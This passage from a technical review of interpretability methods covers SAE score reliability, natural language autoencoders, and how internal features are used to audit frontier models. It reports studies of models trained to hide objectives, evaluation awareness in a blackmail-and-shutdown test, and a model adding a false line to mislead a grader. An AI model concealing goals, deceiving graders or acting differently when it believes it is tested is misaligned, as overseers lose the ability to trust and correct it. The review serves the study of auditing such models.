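The scores also agreed less about similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the four similar ones. Even the one-feature and ten-feature versions of sparse probing disagreed on the similar SAEs, with a correlation of −0.4.

Noise alone could produce a drop of this kind. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

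observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where *R* is the share of a score's variance that would recur in a repeat measurement. Two scores that measure exactly the same property, each with an *R* of 0.2, would correlate at only 0.2. Similar SAEs have smaller real differences, which lowers *R* and therefore the agreement between scores. So the +0.08 is poor evidence that the scores measure different things. The +0.44 is more informative, because noise should matter less when the SAEs differ a lot, so more of the remaining disagreement probably comes from what the scores measure. Each group contained only four SAEs, which is too few to calculate how much.

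### How stable a single feature's label score is

SAEBench averages its label score over many features. Van der Ben and colleagues instead followed individual features, to find out whether each keeps its score when the procedure changes. They used SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and usually scored about 250 features per experiment. For simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, they varied one choice at a time:

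- the text corpus, with general web text from the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, and computer code
- the random draw, with five draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones
- the model that writes the label, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with the original label and three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

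ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one condition to another. An ICC of 1 means every feature has the same score under all conditions, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score under one condition does not help predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

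| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Changing the passages has a large effect on every score, while rewording the label has little effect except on fuzzing. One Pythia feature received almost the same label in all five draws, describing algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that a label stays the same therefore does not replace repeating the score.

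The low ICC for detection partly reflects how little the features differed. In the random-draw experiment, most detection scores were within about 0.05 of an average near 0.61. The test used ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed judgement moves a score by 0.05, which is enough to reorder features this close together. The test can't rank these features, but it may still separate very good labels from very bad ones.

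### Whether the corpus reveals noise or specialisation

A feature can score differently on two corpora because it does different things in them. Van der Ben and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and one of their examples illustrates it. A Pythia feature received a label about bacterial species on the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and one about computer viruses on code (0.79). Both labels seem to be right about their own corpus, but it would be a mistake to assume that either describes the feature everywhere.

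They answer that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. As evidence, they report that in both models, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the top ten on the other only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict. But in their results table, 0.68 is Pythia's average over all pairs of corpora, and Apertus's average is 0.97. Both averages include Wikipedia and code, so they don't isolate the comparison between the Pile and C4.

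The random draws are better evidence against the objection, because every draw came from the Pile. In both models, the top ten features by simulation score overlapped between draws no more than expected by chance. Specialisation to a corpus can't explain that, although a feature with several meanings could receive a different label depending on which passages were drawn.

The same caution applies to van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that these choices matter more than the design of the SAE. For detection on Pythia, they attribute 60% of the variance they analysed to the corpus and 1% to the design. But mean detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across three SAE designs. Most of the 60% must therefore come from changes in individual features' scores that largely cancel out, so the 60% figure is weak evidence against comparing the average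 scores of two SAEs.

### Why averages can be stable when single features are not

Averaging over features also explains why Chanin found little noise in label scores when van der Ben and colleagues found a lot. If errors are independent, averaging over *n* features divides the noise by √*n*. In one version of the test, Chanin scored the same 1,000 features in all five runs, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.002 or 0.003 across runs, depending on the SAE. Multiplying by √1,000, or about 32, gives a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 for a single feature. Van der Ben and colleagues' detection results imply a similar figure, about 0.05 between draws.

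Auditors usually judge single features. With noise of 0.06 to 0.09, two features must differ by roughly 0.25 to 0.37 in a single run for the difference to be reliable under the same formula. A feature labelled "being tested" that scores 0.85 is therefore not reliably better labelled than one that scores 0.70, even though 0.15 would be a very large difference between the averages of two SAEs. Chanin's runs all used the same corpus and labelling model, so the full uncertainty is probably larger.

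Averaging does not help when an error affects all features together. The average simulation scores show such a shift:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Van der Ben and colleagues' description of mean scores as stable across most conditions holds for detection, but not for simulation or purity, which both changed greatly between draws. The two models' averages rose and fell together even though the models have different features, which suggests a cause in the procedure, such as a shared random seed. Whatever the cause, using more features would not have removed this shared variation.

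A shift shared by all scores also lowers the ICC without changing which features score best. But judging from the published averages and spreads, removing the shift would raise Pythia's ICC for simulation only from about zero to about 0.12, which is still poor.

### Features that do not recur across training runs

Another source of variation is the random start of SAE training, which, unlike the measurement changes discussed so far, can change the features themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starts. They paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner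 in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that recurred in more runs had better label scores on average, but some features with high scores did not recur. One feature, labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

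How often features recur depends partly on how the SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design than with SAEs that keep only the *k* largest entries. They also found more overlap with smaller dictionaries and longer training, and they cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features recurred in small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a less pessimistic interpretation. It found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. The unstable features also lie in subspaces of the activation space that recur across runs. Two runs may find the same plane, for instance, but represent it with different pairs of directions, which would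 be a failure of identifiability rather than noise.

This is only partly reassuring for an auditor. A rare feature, such as one for safety tests, contributes little to average reconstruction even if it matters a lot when active. If such a feature doesn't recur but its region does, the auditor could study the region instead of relying on one direction within it.

Good benchmark scores are not evidence that an SAE's features will recur, either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the larger run on reconstruction and sparse probing, but only 2.2% of features met Paulo and Belrose's standard. At 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. They advise checking reproducibility whenever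 a study examines individual features.

### How well random features score

A score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without a null baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built three baselines by keeping parts of an SAE at or near random values. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the encoder. The second fixed the encoder's weights at random and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

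| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These results show that SAEs score almost as well on the usual tests without fully learning the part that each baseline restricts. They don't show that wholly random features would do as well, because training still shaped the rest of each SAE. Even in the third baseline, training could move the restricted features a long way towards something useful. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, to any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

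Chanin tested a more thoroughly random SAE, with random encoder and decoder weights and a threshold chosen to match the usual number of active features. Its label score was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE under the same conditions. The gap in RAVEL disentangle scores was much larger, with 0.29 for the random SAE and 0.70 for the trained one. Training therefore improves label scores, but an SAE can score fairly well without it, probably because similar passages have similar activations, so even a random direction selects passages with something in common.

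Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data raise a separate concern about rare concepts. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave the same way, an auditor looking for a rare concept may find a feature with a respectable label score even though the SAE has not learned the concept's true direction.

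Label scores can't show whether a feature's direction matches its label, because they are calculated without the direction. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that each feature kept its pattern of activity but received another feature's direction. The label score remained at 0.79, while RAVEL's disentangle score fell to 0.29. Steering with one of these features would push the model towards a concept unrelated to the feature's label.

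## How internal features are used in audits of frontier models

In the audits that Anthropic has described, auditors usually form a suspicion by examining the model's internals, then use other evidence to confirm or refute it. An exercise from 2025 is the best-known early example.

### The hidden-objective audit of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

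*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without being told its hidden objective, and three of them found it. Anthropic researchers also located an SAE feature for reward-model bias in this model, and such features were often active at the token that opens the model's answer. A feature with that label is a strong hint if it is active while the model writes a recipe, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to exploit the biases. The synthetic documents did show where the idea came from, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier successes on this model depended on access to its training data.

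The SAE depended on that data too. When Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents later in 2025, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE acted as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which documents matter, so an SAE trained on ordinary text may have no feature for the concept the auditor needs.

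### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic published a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs of text and has no dictionary of features. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token in it. The researchers replace the numbers for that token with the activation *h* they want to explain, and the verbalizer writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads the description, without *h*, and outputs an estimate *ĥ*. The score is the share of variance explained:

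FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training improves both models at once. The reconstructor learns by regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the real activations as targets. Because the verbalizer outputs discrete words, it learns by reinforcement instead, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely.

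Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of each text. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8. An additional penalty helps keep the text readable.

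The reconstruction leaves out between 20% and 40% of the variance, and as with SAEs, the missing part could include a rare concept that an auditor cares about.

### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

The training objective rewards text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, even if the text is false. The two models might develop a private code in which ordinary words stand for something else. Or a description of a passage about Korean history might name a Korean king who does not appear in it. The name still makes the reconstructor's estimate more accurate, so training does little to discourage the error.

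Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but condensing also removes real information. These results are decent evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

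False details are a bigger problem. The researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract claims about the input and check them against it. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. This is the most direct evidence that a better reconstruction score does not mean more truthful text.

Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. All these results come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. An auditor who uses them to decide which claims about the model's beliefs to trust is assuming that the same patterns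 hold there.

### How auditors checked NLA readings

Training data provided the clearest confirmation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA text mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. The NLA reading did not have to be accurate in every detail, because the researchers could test their guess against the data.

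In another case, the testers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. It mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, found that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". This supported the claim that the model had already worked out 491. It is weaker evidence that the model didn't plan to deceive, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

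The researchers could also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering direction. In one test, the instructions rewarded even numbers although the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of direction. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the word in the answer. Like other steering results, this shows that the direction can change the output, not that the original description was accurate. The behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

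### Unspoken awareness of being tested

In an Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA text described a constructed scenario "designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when the belief should change. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had a language model grade the NLA description for each token, and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

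They made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests against real use | More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% (2 of 50) for Claude Code sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Readings rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | Readings fell or stayed level on all eleven tests, though several changes were within noise |

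On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote about being tested. If the readings of its internal features are right, an auditor who relied on its written reasoning would have missed its awareness of being tested on those seven.

The comparison with real use is essential because of the rule for counting transcripts. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions and its errors were independent, the rule would flag about 39% of transcripts. Even an error rate of 0.1% would flag about 5%. The result for Claude Code suggests that errors were rare, but with only 50 sessions, the true share of sessions flagged could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. So a test that counted 6% of transcripts as aware is not clearly different from ordinary use.

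Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The model was not being tested, and nothing suggests that it thought it was, so the method may detect test-like content rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. A tool that detected such content would also respond more to real tests than to ordinary use, and less to tests rewritten to be more realistic. Steering doesn't fully separate these explanations either, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, and the tool might have been reading what they added.

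Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings track relative levels of awareness. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the NLA readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because they sampled only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. Low readings are therefore poor evidence that a model was unaware of being tested.

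### NLAs on the hidden-objective model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from 2025, this time training an NLA and an SAE on general text without the synthetic documents. They gave them to an investigating agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Even if the labels were correct, they didn't lead the agents to the explanation that connected the biases.

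However, the NLA began as a copy of the model it was describing, which had been trained on the synthetic documents. When its text named the Oxford study, the name could have come from the activation or from the NLA's own weights. The difference hardly mattered for this audit, because either source shows that the model had learned about the study. It would matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

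Three other details limit the result. The explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models, so the choice of layer alone could have hidden the answer. The researchers also changed the earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. That may be fairer, but it favours tools that read internals. When agents could search only the early training data, they often found the synthetic documents there almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

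### AuditBench and the gap between tools and agents

A single model with a planted objective can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russian interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each version its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train it not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 versions.

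The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs with each tool on each of the 56 models.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
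| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Five tools that did, including SAEs and two kinds of steering, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. When the models had the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

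Tools that did well in a separate test did not always help the agent. While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues quickly checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. They call the difference between a tool's results on such checks and the agent's success with it the tool-to-agent gap, and their case studies suggest several causes. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agents never used it. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those faults. On a model that cheats at programming by writing code to fit the test cases, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

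The SAE helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, because features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. Three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

SAE features may still be useful in audits despite these numbers. The SAE came from the original Llama, so its features and labels predated the planted behaviours. The agent also received features from a fixed set of 50 general prompts and could not run the SAE on prompts of its own. If a behaviour appears only when someone mentions a particular company, those prompts might never activate the relevant feature. Letting the agent form a hypothesis and then check the feature on new text would test the labels more fairly, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of them.

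### Planted objectives and reference atlases

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, published in July, try to separate what is unusual about a model from what it shares with others. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on four open models together. To attach a fifth model, they kept the dictionary fixed and fitted only a linear map *D* from its features *z* to the new model's activations *h*. They then trained a second SAE on the remainder:

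r = h − Dz

In principle, the remainder contains whatever the reference models lack. Wu and Che planted three odd objectives, including promotion of an invented dessert brand, in versions of two open models, Mistral and Qwen. They ranked the remainder's features by how much more active they were on transcripts showing the objective than on controls. A feature matching the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary SAE ranked twelfth, and the best from a dictionary trained on a pair of models ranked ninth.

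The ranking required transcripts that already displayed the objective. An auditor with such transcripts already knows what to look for, so the experiment tests how well the method finds a mechanism for a known behaviour rather than how well it discovers an unknown behaviour. An auditor who reads the top twenty labels would also find the relevant feature if it ranked ninth or twelfth.

Wu and Che then suppressed the top six directions while the model was generating answers. The planted behaviour fell from 100% of answers to none, which is strong evidence that those directions jointly affect the behaviour, but not that any single label is right. They also report that the planted behaviour stayed at zero on unrelated control prompts, but it was already zero there before the intervention, so this result provides little evidence about side effects. They acknowledge that such interventions can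 make answers generic.

The remainder can also include features that are not unusual but that the atlas reconstructs poorly. On ordinary text, the atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. Even for the models it was trained on, it left between 31% and 53%. The remainder can miss relevant features too, because anything that all the reference models share counts as normal. If they all recognise tests, a feature for "being tested" might never appear in the remainder.

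Researchers can verify findings much more easily when they have planted the behaviour themselves than in a real audit, because they know the right answer, can compare the model with an unaltered copy, and can produce as many examples as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while natural misbehaviour may be more diffuse.

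In a study of unplanted behaviour in Qwen, Wu and Che found a cluster of features in the remainder for topics such as emergency powers and media suspensions. Suppressing the cluster reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code and similar subjects hardly changed. The cluster clearly affects how Qwen discusses politics, but there is no answer key for checking whether the description of it is complete, and it might not have appeared in the remainder with a different set of reference models.

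### What recent system cards claim

AI companies publish system cards, long reports on how they tested a model before release. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training run in which the model had to avoid macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA text described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's own reasoning did not. Anyone can see that the line is false, but the evidence for the motive comes only from the NLA.

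Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a finding about the internals of one should largely apply to the other. For the Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a language model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

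*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), argues that the 43% figure is easy to misread. The share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test could be higher, because a transcript with clear awareness but no link to a choice scores 5 or less and so isn't counted. The share in which awareness changed the outcome could be lower, because the judge looks for a plausible connection but doesn't remove the awareness to see what happens. The post also objects that the card barely estimates whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

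The increase from 36% to 43% is also ambiguous. Some of it could come from better reading tools rather than greater evaluation awareness, if Anthropic trains those tools separately for each model, as it does with NLAs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The relevant public finding about GPT-6 Astra concerns its written reasoning rather than its internal features. OpenAI reported that this reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Similarly, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Both findings make internal evidence more valuable, but not more accurate.

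In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring and investigating incidents. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

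### What access each test needs

Someone outside the company can repeat only the tests that their access allows:

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Questioning the model, with or without generated prompts | The model's answers |
| Raw text completion, or starting the model's answer for it | Control over the format of the input |
| Reading SAE features or NLA text | Recorded activations and a tool trained for the model |
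| Steering and ablation | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
| Tracing a behaviour to its source | Search access to the training data |

Access to activations is not much use without a suitable tool for interpreting them, and building one can take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for Google's Gemma-3-27B, which is far smaller than frontier models. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to generate, so describing the activations at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

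Outside assessors gained more access in 2026. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* reported that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

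OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

To check some claims about a model's internals themselves, assessors need access that lets them change activations as well as read them. Suppose a company reports that a model refused to blackmail an engineer for ethical reasons, and that a feature for "being tested" was active but didn't affect the refusal. An assessor with recorded activations can confirm that the feature was active. To find out whether it affected the refusal, the assessor has to suppress it and run the test again, or rely on the company to do so.

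## How an auditor can judge conflicting scores

When two scores for a feature conflict, an auditor needs to know whether the conflict is real and what it means for the decision at hand. Published checklists help with part of this. Joshi and colleagues give ten pieces of advice on scores that compare features with known factors, and van der Ben and colleagues give a stability test and a list of details to report with label scores. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) adds rules for interpreting probes, based on experiments on whether language models represent options they don't choose.

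None of them explains what to conclude when two sound scores disagree about a label. The steps marked "inference" in the table address this case, based on the experiments in earlier sections. They are not an established standard, and the whole procedure is untested.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Split the label into its claims | Scores for different claims can conflict without either being wrong | Inference |
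| Keep only scores that test the claim at issue | Other scores can't confirm or refute it | Inference, plus Joshi and colleagues on each score's assumptions |
| Run a null baseline | Some scores are high for features that carry no information | Joshi and colleagues |
| Run a planted concept | A failed test means little if it also misses known cases | Inference, extending Sion's advice on positive controls |
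| Check that the gap exceeds the noise | Repeating a score can change it a lot | Van der Ben and colleagues |
| Interpret the pattern that remains | Different patterns support different uses of the feature | Inference |

### Choosing the scores

An auditor seldom needs all five claims in a label. To pick transcripts for closer reading, the auditor only needs a feature that is active mostly on relevant ones. To argue that a model did not notice a test, the auditor needs a feature that is active whenever the model notices one. Arguing about motive also requires evidence that the model uses the feature. Writing down the claim before looking at the scores helps, because an auditor with six scores can otherwise find one to support almost any conclusion.

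The auditor can then set aside scores that test neither the claim nor anything the claim depends on. For instance, a label score can't support a claim about steering, because it did not change when Chanin shuffled the features' directions.

Joshi and colleagues consider a score interpretable only if the data and the representation fit its assumptions and the sample is large enough. They regard MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement as reliable when the factors are independent and there is one feature for each, but an SAE meets neither condition. They describe R² as robust to surplus features in one caption but mark it as failing in their summary table. The table is consistent with their own experiment, in which R² fell sharply.

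### Null baselines and planted concepts

Joshi and colleagues recommend a random representation for comparison. For a single feature, an auditor can instead score a set of random directions, using the same passages and scoring model. A label score of 0.85 is impressive if random directions average 0.5, but much less so if they average 0.7.

An auditor can easily get the chance level wrong. In one of Sion's experiments, a decoder read a model's activations and had to identify which of two rejected routes continued. The prompts came in pairs with opposite right answers, and Sion at first assumed that guessing would get both right 25% of the time. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers within a pair gets both right half the time, even if it uses no information from the activations. Sion discovered this by simulating such strategies before collecting the data, and switched to scoring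 each prompt separately against a chance level of 50%.

A probe also needs to beat a classifier that reads only the text. In Sion's main experiment, the probe got both members right in only 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Sion also found that a decoder could work out the rejected route by elimination if it could identify the chosen one. A probe for "being tested" may take a similar shortcut by detecting only that the transcript looks like a test. That can be enough for monitoring, but it isn't evidence that the model has concluded it is being tested.

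A null baseline measures how often a test gives a positive result when there is nothing to find. An auditor can measure how often the test misses something real by planting a concept in a copy of the model. For example, they might train the copy to refuse requests that contain a code word, find the feature that best matches the code word, and suppress it. If the copy still refuses these requests, then seeing no effect from suppressing the feature under audit is weak evidence that the original model doesn't use that feature.

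In Sion's own negative result, the decoder passed its positive controls and then scored 52.1%, where chance was 50%. Sion does not conclude from this that the model lacks a representation of the rejected route. Planted concepts are also likely to be easier to find than natural ones, so the miss rate for natural concepts is probably higher than the rate measured on planted ones. AuditBench gives a similar warning about planted behaviours.

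### Checking that the gap exceeds the noise

To check stability, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a label score with new random draws of passages, which takes little extra work and often reveals the most variation. They treat a score as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. They also compare the top-ranked features from different draws and require at least twice the overlap expected by chance. They say scores must pass both tests before being compared, but that passing doesn't guarantee the scores measure the right thing.

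The overlap threshold is very low. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share about 0.4 features on average, so a score can pass if its top-ten lists share an average of about 0.8. An auditor who relied on a feature from one list would have little reason to expect it in the next.

Both thresholds apply to a set of features. For individual features, the auditor can repeat the scoring and use the formula for the smallest reliable difference. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.06 between draws and the auditor averages five draws for each of two features, the averages must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be reliable. With only one draw per feature, the scores must differ by more than twice as much.

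Van der Ben and colleagues also say that a published label score should come with the corpus, the number of activating passages and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the labelling model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. An auditor who receives only a score from a company could ask for the same details.

### What each pattern of conflict allows

If the conflict survives these checks, it probably reflects a real property of the feature. The table covers five common patterns.

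| Pattern | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise but insensitive | Activity can raise an alarm | Inactivity cannot give an all-clear | Collect varied examples of the concept, including silent cases |
| Readable but without causal effect | The auditor can monitor the concept | The reading does not show a motive | Suppress every copy of the information |
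| Causal but unselective | The feature affects the behaviour | The effect may not come from the labelled concept | Measure other concepts at natural steering strengths |
| Separated but split over features | Each feature is clean, but none covers the concept | Suppressing one feature says little about use | Pool the related features and test them together |
| Stable on average but unstable singly | The auditor can compare whole SAEs | The score of any one feature may not hold up | Repeat that feature's score on new draws |

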